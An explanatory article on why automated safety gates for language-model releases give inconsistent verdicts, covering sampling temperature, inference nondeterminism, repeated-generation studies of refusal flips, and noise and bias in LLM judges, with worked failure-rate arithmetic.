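# Flaky safety tests for language models: gating releases on failure rates over repeated generations

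## What a safety gate decides, and why it can be flaky

A safety gate is an automatic check that a new version of a language-model system must pass before it reaches users. The gate sends a fixed set of harmful or adversarial prompts to the new version, scores the answers, and either allows or blocks the release. The practice comes from ordinary software. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes two rounds of automated tests, one before a programmer's change enters the shared codebase and another before a release. Every test for the project has to pass in both rounds.

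Language models are hard to test this way because most of them choose their words partly at random. The same model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. A gate that sends each prompt once will therefore sometimes block and sometimes pass the same system, so readers can't tell from the result alone whether the system got worse.

### One safety test from start to finish

A safety test consists of a harmful prompt, such as a request for dangerous instructions, and a rule that defines which responses are unsafe. For each prompt, the model produces one sampled response, called a generation. A suite of prompts produces too many responses for a person to label, so a classifier called the judge labels them. The judge is usually a second language model with a written rubric. The gate then applies its condition to the labels and returns only "pass" or "block".

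Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, carried out every step in this chain except the gate. He gave 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four fairly small open models, and had a judge sort each response into one of three classes: refuse, comply, or "partial", which meant limited information with caveats. The partial class shows why the test has to include the rule for which responses count as unsafe. For one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labelled 5.9% of responses as compliance and another 10.9% as partial. On the same responses, the model fails about 6% of the time if only full compliance counts as unsafe, and nearly 17% of the time (own arithmetic) if partial answers count too.

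Any change that could alter what users receive is a reason to run the gate. Such changes include a new model version, a fine-tune (further training of the model on new examples), a change to the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and an edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation). Even small edits to the system prompt can matter. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) cites several studies in which formatting or punctuation alone changed a model's behaviour.

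In each of these cases, an accepted version already exists. Its failure rate, the share of its generations that the judge labels unsafe, is the baseline. The gate is meant to catch a regression, which is a real rise above that baseline. A gate that only compares versions doesn't check whether the baseline was tolerable, so it can pass a bad model that hasn't gotten worse.

### How often the gate blocks an unchanged model

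Suppose the suite has 50 prompts and the accepted model gives an unsafe response to each 2% of the time. The gate sends each prompt once and blocks the release if any response is unsafe. If we run this gate on the accepted model itself, the model should pass, because nothing has changed.

Each prompt gets a safe response with probability 0.98. If the generations are independent, all 50 are safe with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The gate therefore blocks the unchanged model in about 64% of runs (own arithmetic).

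At a 2% failure rate, the accepted model gives an average of one unsafe response per run of fifty prompts. The gate allows none, so the model typically fails it.

Real prompts do not all fail at the same rate, and for a given average, any unevenness makes the gate more likely to block a run. If ten prompts failed 10% of the time and the other forty never did, the average would still be 2%, but the gate would block 65% of runs instead of 64% (own arithmetic).

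*Prompt Injection Evaluations* describes it as common practice in safety evaluation to send each prompt once and call the model "safe" if it refuses and "unsafe" if it complies. Larsen criticizes the standard benchmarks for the same practice. He generated 20 responses to every prompt, using different random seeds and temperatures (the temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words). Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of prompts did not get the same label all 20 times. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, so the verdict from sending it once would depend largely on chance.

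These percentages need careful reading because the models are small, the 20 settings mix low and high sampling temperatures, a shift from "refuse" to "partial" counts as a change, and some of the changes came from the judge. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calls instability a structural property of deployed language models, but its review of earlier work cites Larsen for the claim that refusals in particular are unstable, so it adds less independent support than it may seem to. Larsen's 70,080 responses leave little doubt that refusals can flip, but they don't show how often this happens in the largest current models.

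### Flaky tests in ordinary software

Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same unchanged system. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined 201 code changes that had probably fixed such tests in 51 open-source projects. In a typical case, from the database HBase, a test started a server, waited two seconds and then checked that the server was online. If the server took longer to start, the test failed. The developers fixed the test by making it wait until the server answered.

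In nearly half of the cases that the team could classify, the test didn't wait properly for something. The causes vary with the programming language. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) examined 7,571 flaky tests in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*. They traced 59% to tests that depended on the order in which they ran and 28% to the testing infrastructure. Deliberate randomness in the software accounted for only part of the rest.

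Even a low rate of flakiness adds up across a large suite of ordinary tests, just as the 2% failure rate does across the 50 prompts. About 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and the average project had around 1,000 tests, so Micco estimated that about 15 would fail at any attempted release. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail that Google saw after submission involved a flaky test. People responded by dismissing failures, some of which turned out to be real.

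The usual response is to run the failing test again. Google reran a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. Reruns delay reports of real breakages. If a broken 15-minute test has to fail three times in a row before it is reported, the report takes 45 minutes. Reruns also use compute. Micco, in the 2018 slide deck *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*, put reruns of flaky tests at between 2 and 16% of Google's testing compute. That range is now old, although Gruber and colleagues repeated it in 2021, as did Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues in *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024).

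The other common habit is quarantine, where the team moves the flaky test out of the set that can block a release and files a bug against it. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), a review of 651 articles, reports that this is the most common response among practitioners. Faults the test would have caught can now get through. When a reader of the Google Testing Blog (2016) asked how many flaky tests hid real faults, the reply was that Google kept no accurate count.

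Where the code itself uses random numbers, developers can also fix the seed, the starting value from which a program computes its random sequence. The test then gets the same sequence on every run and behaves the same way. Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022), in *To Seed or Not to Seed*, found 461 tests in 114 machine-learning projects that fail without a fixed seed. They call the fix a workaround, because it makes the test brittle and can hide bugs that appear only with other random sequences.

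### Where the randomness belongs

All of these remedies assume that the program behaves correctly and the test is unreliable, which is often true. The HBase server did come online, but the test checked too early, and no user of the database would have noticed anything.

This is only partly true, even for ordinary code. Of the fixes that Luo and colleagues studied, 24% changed the program, with or without a change to the test, and nearly all of those repaired a real bug. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, studied 10,000 builds of the Chromium browser. If its developers had dismissed every failure that a good flakiness predictor flagged, they would have missed about 76% of the regressions that their tests caught. Part of the reason is that more than a third of the regressions showed up in tests that were flaky at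 some other time.

With a language model the assumption mostly fails, because the randomness is part of the product. If the model gives dangerous instructions in one generation out of fifty, and the judge labels that generation correctly, the test has found a real failure. Users who send the same prompt will get a harmful answer about as often, as long as the deployed system samples its answers the way the test did. Ten thousand such requests would produce about 200 unsafe responses (own arithmetic).

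The usual fixes for flaky tests can hide unsafe behavior when applied to a safety gate. Quarantining every prompt whose label varied would have removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of Larsen's suite. Those are the wrong prompts to remove because, within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were also less stable. A fixed seed would make the gate repeatable, but it would test only one of the many responses users will get to each prompt. Rerunning a test until it passes means waiting for a safe answer from a model that gives safe answers most of the time.

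Rasheed and colleagues report a view, which they credit to Harman and O'Hearn, that engineers should treat every test of ordinary code as flaky by default. They also describe a score that engineers at Facebook devised to measure how flaky each test is, so that they could monitor the reliability of their tests. For a safety test, the analogous quantity is the failure rate over repeated generations. This rate describes the model rather than the test, and it is what the safety test is meant to measure.

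### Two errors and three choices

A gate meant to detect a rise in the failure rate can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by blocking a version that has not become worse, or miss a regression by passing a version that has. Even in a false alarm, the model really did produce an unsafe response; the mistake is inferring that the new version produces such responses more often than the old one.

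The gate in the example makes both errors. It raises a false alarm in 64% of runs on the unchanged model. If the true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4% on every prompt, all 50 responses are safe with probability 0.96⁵⁰, so the gate misses the regression in about 13% of runs and blocks in the other 87% (own arithmetic). A block is thus only about 1.4 times as likely when the failure rate has doubled as when it hasn't changed. A team learns very little from one block and will probably run the suite again. On the unchanged model, it would need fewer than three attempts on average to get a pass (own arithmetic).

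Loosening the pass condition reduces false alarms but makes the gate more likely to miss a real regression. *Balancing effectiveness and flakiness of non-deterministic machine learning tests*, a master's thesis from the University of Illinois, reports that developers of machine-learning software choose the permitted gap between expected and actual results by intuition, and often make it too wide because they want to avoid false failures. Their tests can then miss critical bugs. Teams can make the same mistake with a safety gate, where they will notice the false alarms but may never discover a missed regression.

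How often a gate makes each error depends on three choices, all implicit in the example. The first is what to count: single unsafe responses, prompts that failed at least once, or the share of all generations that were unsafe. The example gate blocks on any unsafe response. The second is the number of generations per prompt, which is one in the example. The third is the width of the tolerance band, the amount by which the measured failure rate may exceed the baseline before the gate blocks. The example has no band. Its gate blocks the accepted model for one unsafe response in 50, even though that 2% rate is exactly the model's baseline.

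## How temperature makes the same prompt pass and fail

The 2% failure rate in the example comes from random draws made while the model writes its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software that runs the model converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

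The temperature, T, enters in the conversion. The formula is the softmax, which gives token i, with logit zᵢ, the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A small T stretches the differences between the logits, so the leading token takes nearly all of the probability. A large T shrinks the differences and gives the other tokens a bigger share. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the token with the highest logit every time. This is greedy decoding.

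### When one token decides the answer

Suppose a model responding to a harmful prompt has only two plausible opening tokens. "Sorry" has a logit of 5 and leads to a refusal, while "Sure" has a logit of 3 and leads to dangerous instructions. The logits differ by 2, so at temperature T the probability of complying is 1 / (1 + exp(2 / T)). That is 0.13% at T = 0.3, 5.4% at T = 0.7 and 11.9% at T = 1.0. With the same model and prompt, the failure rate at the highest of these temperatures is more than 90 times the rate at the lowest.

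The table gives the probability of complying for prompts on which "Sorry" leads by different amounts (own arithmetic).

| Lead of "Sorry" over "Sure" | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | under 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 3.9 | 0% | 0.0002% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.13% | 5.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 33.9% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| −2 | 100% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 88.1% |

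When a prompt has a lead of 8, the model complies about once in 3,000 generations even at T = 1.0, so a team that ran the prompt 20 times would almost certainly see 20 refusals. With a lead of 0.2, the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies at any temperature above zero. Some prompts with leads between these two look safe at T = 0.3 but fail regularly at T = 1.0. The prompts in the running example, which fail 2% of the time, would have a lead of about 3.9 if the product runs at T = 1.0.

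In the last row, "Sure" is the more likely token, so a higher temperature makes the model safer. With two tokens, raising T moves the probability of complying towards one half. The model then fails more often on prompts it usually refuses and less often on prompts it usually answers, so the average failure rate over a suite can rise, fall or stay the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out widely.

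In real answers, a model can start by refusing and then comply, because each later token is also sampled. At high temperatures, thousands of poor tokens each become slightly more probable, which can make the text incoherent. Many products therefore sample only from the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p sampling). These settings also change the failure rate, so a release gate has to use the product's sampling settings as well as its temperature.

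For this reason, published failure rates often can't be compared. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), most papers on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) neither fix the temperature nor report it. A release team can make the same mistake if it measures the baseline at T = 0.7 and tests the new version at T = 1.0. On a suite of prompts with a lead of 3.9, the measured failure rate would then be five times as high with no change to the model (own arithmetic).

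### Why the answer can change at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the most thorough explanation.

Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

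Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) gives results identical to the last bit, and the other operations a model needs to generate text are repeatable in the same way. Many engineers blamed the variation on the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel cores can finish, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size can change between runs depending on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A gate can therefore get slightly different logits for the same prompt at quiet and busy times.

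Rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and" something else. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can swap their ranking, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

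The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many teams use to run open models, have since adopted batch-invariant kernels. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a repeatable answer can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

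Engineers have spent 2026 trying to reduce that overhead. The LLM-42 system generates text with the fast kernels, checks every token against a repeatable calculation and corrects any that differ. *MarginGate* (2026) limits the checks to steps where the top tokens are nearly tied. It checked 18.56% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.50% for a 7-billion-parameter model with more near-ties. The newest of these systems, *CoRun* (2026), keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches so that each request always runs in a batch of the same shape.

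The text of a response can change without changing its safety label. Larsen ran each prompt five times at T = 0 and compared the responses. The text varied for 26.6% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 82.4% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The label changed for only 5.1% and 9.2%, and the judge itself caused some of those changes. Most of the differences at T = 0 were therefore in wording, which a gate would ignore.

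### Gating at temperature zero or with a fixed seed

With these fixes, a team could run its gate at T = 0 on a deterministic server and send each prompt once. The same version would get the same verdict every time. But the gate would no longer test the kind of outputs users receive, unless the product also runs at T = 0.

If a product runs at T = 1.0 and all 50 prompts in its test suite have a lead of 3.9, users get an unsafe response to these prompts 2% of the time. A gate at T = 0 records no failures. If a new version reduces the lead to 3.2, the failure rate for users rises to about 4% (own arithmetic), but the gate still records no failures. It would record none until the lead reached zero, when users would get unsafe responses half the time. A gate at T = 0.3 would do little better, since the accepted version would produce one unsafe response in roughly 8,800 runs of the whole suite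 (own arithmetic).

The same gate exaggerates the change when a prompt crosses the boundary. If the lead falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the failure rate at T = 1.0 rises from 47.5% to 52.5% (own arithmetic). Users would hardly notice that difference, but at T = 0 the prompt goes from always passing to always failing.

Joshi and colleagues formalize the objection by defining q, for each prompt, as the probability that a sampled response is harmful. A test at T = 0 records 1 if the greedy response is harmful and 0 if it is safe, no matter how large q is. They conclude that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk.

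That conclusion is too general. When the greedy response is harmful, the test records 1 even though some sampled responses would be safe, as in the last row of the table. Whether a suite's failure rate is too low or too high therefore depends on its mix of prompts. For a model that refuses most harmful requests, most prompts have a safe greedy response, so the rate is probably too low, as Joshi and colleagues describe.

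The other variant of the proposal keeps the deployed temperature and fixes the seed. If 100 new model versions, each with a true failure rate of 2%, go through the gate from the running example without a fixed seed, each fails about 64% of its attempts. With a fixed seed, about 64 of them fail every time and the other 36 pass every time, provided the versions differ enough for their draws to be independent (own arithmetic). The gate is wrong just as often as before, but rerunning it no longer reveals the error.

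Using a fixed seed doesn't make the comparison between two versions fair either. Once the new version picks a different token from the old one, the same random numbers apply to different text. Even a single version can give different outputs with the same seed, because rounding can change the logits. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI offers a seed setting but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

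Repeatable output is still useful for debugging, because an engineer who has found an unsafe response can reproduce it and test a repair. Joshi and colleagues distinguish repeatable output from distributional reproducibility, a weaker property that requires only that repeated runs give the same outcomes at the same rates. A release gate needs only the weaker property, because it has to get roughly the same failure rate each time it tests an unchanged version, and it can do that even if no two responses match.

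A team could also make the product match the gate by deploying it at T = 0. Larsen recommends lower temperatures where safety is critical, because they make the model's decisions more consistent. But if the greedy response to a prompt is harmful, nearly everyone who sends that prompt would get that response.

### Flip rates in four small models

Larsen's experiment shows how much temperature matters in real models. He tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures to get 20 responses to each prompt. A prompt counts as flipped at a given temperature if its five responses did not all get the same label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped. I calculated the means for T = 0.3 and T = 0.7.

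| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 | 19.4 |

Flips become more common as the temperature rises, but how much more varies widely by model. Llama's flip rate more than quadruples between T = 0 and T = 1.0, while Qwen 3's hardly changes after T = 0.3. On average, the biggest increase comes between T = 0 and T = 0.3, so a team that tests at T = 0 because its product runs at a low temperature would miss much of the variation.

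Five seeds will miss many prompts that fail rarely, and more seeds would reveal more flips. If the model gives an unsafe response to a prompt 2% of the time, five generations include at least one unsafe response only about 10% of the time (own arithmetic).

Larsen's three labels, however, inflate the flip rate for a gate that only distinguishes safe from unsafe. Over all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. With only two labels, the average share of prompts that got both verdicts falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe and to 11.4% if they count as safe.

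Verdicts flipped most often at T = 1.0, but the rate of full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that the hottest setting made some responses too incoherent to count as help, which is plausible because he used neither top-k nor top-p sampling to remove unlikely tokens. Some of the drop could also come from prompts that the models usually answered, since a higher temperature makes refusals more likely on those. A gate that tracks the average failure rate could therefore show an improvement at a temperature where individual verdicts are least reliable.

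The flips were concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, and the models complied with these requests 45.9% of the time. About 22% of the hacking prompts were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. This fits the two-token example, which predicts that most flips occur near the boundary between refusing and complying.

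The exact category figures should be read with caution, because the copyright, hacking and misinformation percentages imply about 132 unstable prompts in total, but the highest total that Larsen reports for any single model is about 125 (own arithmetic). This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between copyright and self-harm, so the ranking probably holds. The gap also means that a gate's flakiness depends on the mix of categories in its suite, so a team that adds many copyright prompts will see more flips from an unchanged model.

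Larsen also measured how often a single response gets the same label as the majority of responses to that prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B with five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These percentages are too high because each response under test is also one of the five that set the majority. Consider a prompt that is equally likely to get a safe or an unsafe response. A single response would agree with the majority of five fresh ones half the time, but when it is one of the five, it agrees about 69% of the time (own arithmetic). The effect is small for stable prompts and largest for the unstable ones that make a gate flaky.

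Agreement with the majority is also an odd target for a safety test. If one response in five contains dangerous instructions, the majority label is "safe", and the dangerous response counts as the mistake. Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is enough at T = 0. That is true if the aim is to predict the model's other greedy responses, but one greedy response does not necessarily predict what users will get at T = 0.7.

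### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Five seeds are too few to estimate the failure rate of a single prompt. Keita Broadwater, an independent researcher, tested fewer prompts but generated many more responses to each, using a method he calls Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing. The name comes from electronics, where engineers run components hot to expose faults sooner. Here the stress is mainly the sampling temperature, and each generation counts as an independent trial that passes or fails.

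*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* applies the method to 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with five from each of 18 risk categories. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by generating three responses per prompt at T = 0, then sampled each prompt 100 times at T = 0, 50 times at T = 0.5 and 20 times at T = 0.8.

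The main result is that two models with similar scores on the short test failed at different rates over repeated generations. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 generations per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Failures included incoherent text and any answer to a harmful request that lacked an explicit refusal. If only harmful content counts, the rates fall to 1.3% and 5.4%.

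The number of generations can't explain this gap, although Broadwater presents it as evidence that a short test hides failures. Three generations and 100 generations from the same model at the same temperature have the same expected average. In the short test, each failed response loses at least half a point, so a score of 0.978 means a failure rate of at most 4.4% (own arithmetic). Under the same scoring, Gemma's labels in the long test would give it about 0.88 (own arithmetic). Chance could not produce a difference that large over 270 responses, so something else must have changed between the two tests.

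A shorter companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports consistent results. With only three generations per prompt, three of the models failed between about 7 and 11% of the time and the fourth failed 31.9% of the time, so even this short test separated the worst model from the rest.

Repetition reveals which prompts fail occasionally. In the short test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures, and a few prompts failed all three times. With 100 generations per prompt, fewer prompts had a clean record on every model. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three times in a row, but a 13% chance of passing 100 times (own arithmetic).

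The two papers report different effects of temperature on failure rates. In a preliminary test on Gemma alone, with different prompts, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1.0. Broadwater describes a similar rise in the comparison of all four models. The longer paper, which used the same prompts and the same number of generations at each temperature, found little change between T = 0 and T = 0.8 for GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen, but the failure rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to about 3%.

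The matched comparison is the better evidence, and the labels help explain the fall. At T = 0, incoherent text made up about 6 of the 8 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate. Harmful answers and missing refusals together made up less than 2 points, so even if both had disappeared at T = 0.8, most of the improvement would still have come from more coherent writing (own arithmetic). For that model, a gate at T = 0 would have measured a higher failure rate than users met at T = 0.8, and most of the failures it counted would not have been harmful compliance.

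### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Larsen leaves open whether models with at least 70 billion parameters, or closed commercial models, flip as often. GPT-4o, the one large commercial model in Broadwater's test, also failed some of the time under repeated sampling, and its failure rate barely changed with temperature. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about 2026 frontier models.

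Output at T = 0 also varies in large models. Qwen3-235B, which gave 80 different answers about Feynman, has almost 20 times as many parameters as the largest model Larsen tested (own arithmetic). But that experiment used a harmless question and shows only that the text changed.

Joshi and colleagues claim that greedy tests understate real risk more as models become more capable, because better models give safer greedy responses but still produce harmful ones when sampled repeatedly. They describe the results in their safety table as simulations, so the claim is a hypothesis that still needs measurements.

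The softmax gives some reason to expect that a model with better safety training would flip less often. If training raised the lead on every prompt from 3.9 to 8, the failure rate at T = 1.0 would drop from 2% to about 0.03%, and the 50-prompt suite would produce one unsafe response in about 60 runs (own arithmetic). The gate would rarely be flaky, but measuring the failure rate would take far more generations.

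Such a suite would soon stop being useful, and a team would probably replace it with harder prompts. Larsen used plain harmful requests without jailbreaks and notes that disguised or adversarial prompts may show a different pattern. A jailbreak that works by narrowing refusal's lead over compliance would move even a well-trained model back towards the boundary between the two, where the verdict depends on which response is sampled. A team can't work out from a 7-billion-parameter model's flip rates how close its own prompts are to that boundary. It has to send them repeatedly to its own model, at the settings its users get.

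## Randomness and error added by the judge

A gate counts the responses that the judge labels unsafe, but the judge makes mistakes. A noisy judge can give the same response different labels on different runs, while a biased judge consistently errs in one direction, for example by labelling many harmless responses unsafe. Generating more responses averages out the random label changes but doesn't correct the bias.

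### Different labels for the same response

To measure judge noise, a team needs several identical copies of a response. Larsen found such copies among the five responses generated for each prompt at T = 0. All five were byte-for-byte identical for 643 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so any difference in their labels came from the judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge gave mixed labels for one of the 643 Llama prompts (0.2%) and nine of the 154 Qwen prompts (5.8%).

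Larsen also compared pairs of identical responses across all four temperatures. The judge gave the two copies different labels in 0.44% of Llama pairs and 3.61% of Qwen pairs. It was about eight times as noisy on Qwen's responses as on Llama's, so a team can't assume that the noise measured on one model applies to another.

At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0 therefore came from the judge alone. The real number is probably higher, because the check excludes every prompt whose responses differed by even one character. If the judge were equally noisy on all 876 prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81 flips. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of about 45 (own arithmetic).

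The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested the effect of judge temperature. Two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, gave up to ten verdicts on each jailbreak prompt, and a jailbreak counted as a success only if every verdict was "unsafe". At temperature 0, requiring ten unsafe verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. At temperature 1.0, the measured rate was 15 to 54 percentage points lower, with the largest drop, from 86% to 32%, when all ten verdicts had to be unsafe.

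Requiring the same verdict ten times in a row magnifies even slight noise. A judge that labels a response unsafe 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 35% of the time (own arithmetic).

The size of the effect is uncertain. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a test set of 10 prompts in their results but 1,000 in an appendix. With only 10 prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. Their introduction also says that a higher judge temperature inflates the rate by up to 54 points, while their results section reports a fall of that size. The result at temperature 0 is safer to rely on, because a judge that always picks its most likely label should almost always give the same text the same label.

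In a release gate, judge noise is more likely to raise the measured failure rate. When 98% of responses are safe, most random label changes turn "safe" into "unsafe". The jailbreaks in that experiment usually worked, so most of the changes there turned "unsafe" into "safe".

### Two judges, one set of responses

Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses. Most of these were refusals, however, so two judges that assigned labels at random, each in its usual proportions, would still agree about 71% of the time (own arithmetic). Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

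kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here, the observed agreement is 0.891 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.712, so the chance-corrected agreement is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62.

Claude gave the more severe label in about 81% of the disagreements (own arithmetic). It labelled 940 responses as full compliance that Llama had labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only six times. If only full compliance counts as unsafe, the same responses have a failure rate of 5.6% with the Llama judge and 8.3% with Claude (own arithmetic). Claude disagrees with itself too rarely to explain most of this gap. Larsen suggests that Claude applies a stricter definition of refusal.

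Larsen had no human labels, so he could not tell which judge was more accurate. When he kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating that drop as a measure of judge noise. Two judges can make the same error, and some of the disputed responses may reflect real changes in the model's behaviour.

Simpler judges can produce much larger gaps. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as unsafe, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B with a written rubric. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

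Neither the classifier nor the Qwen judge was always stricter. An attack that uses fictional scenarios had a success rate of 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the Qwen judge. A judge's errors can therefore depend on the style of the responses, which matters when a new version of a model writes differently from the old one.

### How bias changes the measured failure rate

Two quantities describe how often a judge is right. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. The measured failure rate combines the unsafe responses that the judge catches with the safe ones that it labels unsafe by mistake:

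measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, as in the running example, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The judge then correctly flags 1.8% of all responses (0.02 × 0.90) and wrongly flags 2.94% (0.98 × 0.03). The measured failure rate is about 4.7%, and 62% of the flagged responses are false positives (own arithmetic).

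These error rates are realistic for a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for GPT-5.4, although the model was comparing items from scientific peer reviews rather than judging safety.

The table shows what happens when either the model or the judge changes (own arithmetic).

| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured failure rate |
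|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 97% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 90% | 97% | 4.7% |
| 4% | 90% | 97% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 90% | 95% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 90% | 99% | 4.6% |

With the original judge, the measured rate averages at least 3%, even for a model that never fails. This floor hides regressions, because the measured rate rises by only 37% when the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A gate set to block when the measured rate doubles would not, on average, block until the true rate had risen from 2% to about 7.4% (own arithmetic).

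The floor also makes the simple gate, which blocks a release if any of 50 responses is labeled unsafe, almost useless. It would block the unchanged model in 91% of runs and a model with twice the true failure rate in 96%. With a perfect judge, it would block the unchanged model in 64% of runs (own arithmetic).

The last two rows of the table show the effect of changing the judge. If an update lowers the judge's specificity from 97% to 95%, the measured failure rate rises to 6.7%, slightly higher than if the model's true failure rate had doubled. If an update raises specificity to 99% just as the true failure rate doubles, the measured rate falls slightly and the gate does not flag a regression.

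False positives matter more as failures become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Pinterest uses to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false positives. Pinterest therefore writes its judge prompts to minimize false positives while still catching enough violations.

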